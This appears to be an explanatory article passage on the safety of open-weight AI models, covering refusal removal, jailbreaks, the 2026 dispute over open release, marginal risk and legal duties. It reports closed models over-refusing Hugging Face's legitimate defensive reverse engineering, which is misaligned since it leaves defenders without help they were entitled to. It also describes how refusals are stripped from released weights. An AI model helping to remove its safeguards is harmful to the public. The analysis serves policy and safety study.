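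The author also said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, a better-trained replacement would gain the developer little time. Google told the Financial Times that this is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own thoroughly before launch. A person close to Meta said the company withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds ways to reduce that risk sufficiently.

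Developers are trying to make refusals harder to remove, but current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Filtering the training data remains the more durable safeguard.

### Why prompts still matter

Defending an open-weight model against jailbreaks is nearly pointless when a determined person runs the model alone, because that person can easily remove its refusals instead. They will use whichever method is easiest, so making one harder does little good while the other remains available.

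Many other people never modify the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations that can modify a model. An ordinary user can still download a version that somebody else has modified, so lack of skill limits misuse less than it seems to. Hardware is a stronger barrier, because the largest open-weight models need expensive computers and some expertise to run, which most people do not have.

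People who use a model on someone else's servers cannot edit its weights, so they have to get past its refusals through the input. When a business puts an open-weight model behind a public chatbot, jailbreaks and retrieved documents are therefore the main threats to the model's refusals, unless an attacker breaks into the servers. The business can install a repaired version, as any other host can, and has good commercial reasons to do so.

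Jailbreak defences on open models also matter for closed models, because some attacks work on both and a closed model's host never sees failed attempts on an open model.

### The dispute over open release

Openness also helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering because they misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate instead. Over-refusal was a serious obstacle to defenders in this case. Defenders who control a model can adjust what it refuses to suit their work.

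Public weights also let outsiders inspect a model. Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to find a refusal direction, as did Qi and colleagues to measure how shallow refusals are. Much of what developers of closed models know about repairing refusals comes from this kind of research.

A dispute over open release broke out the same month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying US systems. In response, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. CBS News counted more than 70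 signatories, and by August 3 there were more than 270.

The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams can find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since these models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It concedes that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

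Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied that his company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He agreed that they widen access and increase competition, at least for some uses. He wrote that banning US businesses from using them would not stop people who want to cause harm, because such people are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that in biology a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

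Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the signatories include Nvidia and several cloud companies that profit when customers run models themselves. Neither argument depends on who makes it, and both sides agree that nobody can recall released weights. They mainly disagree about who gains more from access, which probably differs by field. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can often fix it and send the fix to users within days, but no one can distribute a new vaccine that fast. The letter's case is therefore stronger for cybersecurity, which supplies its main example, than for biology.

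### The argument from marginal risk

Supporters of open release also argue that a new model's danger should be judged only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor models and to act as they became more capable.

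A small model that only repeats what existing open models offer adds little risk, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks for only light checks on models well below the frontier. The argument that a release adds little risk is less convincing when the model is compared with a closed model of similar ability. The closed model's host can block requests and repair flaws, so a released model can add risk even if it scores the same on every capability test.

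The warning from Wallace and colleagues about a series of small increases applies here too. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, the total increase is about 160%, and nobody can withdraw the earlier releases.

### Who decides, and what the law requires

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that each developer decides for itself whether to release a model, without a shared standard. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models for extra safety testing and published the results. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks but published no comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, perhaps limiting access to some weights to verified users and approved purposes. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

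Existing legal duties are less clear. Özcan and colleagues describe binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, as still in its early stages. Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which have all released open weights, have signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the code is non-binding, but signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. That commitment is much easier to keep for a hosted model, because developers cannot report misuse of a downloaded copy unless someone tells them about it. The report also says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.
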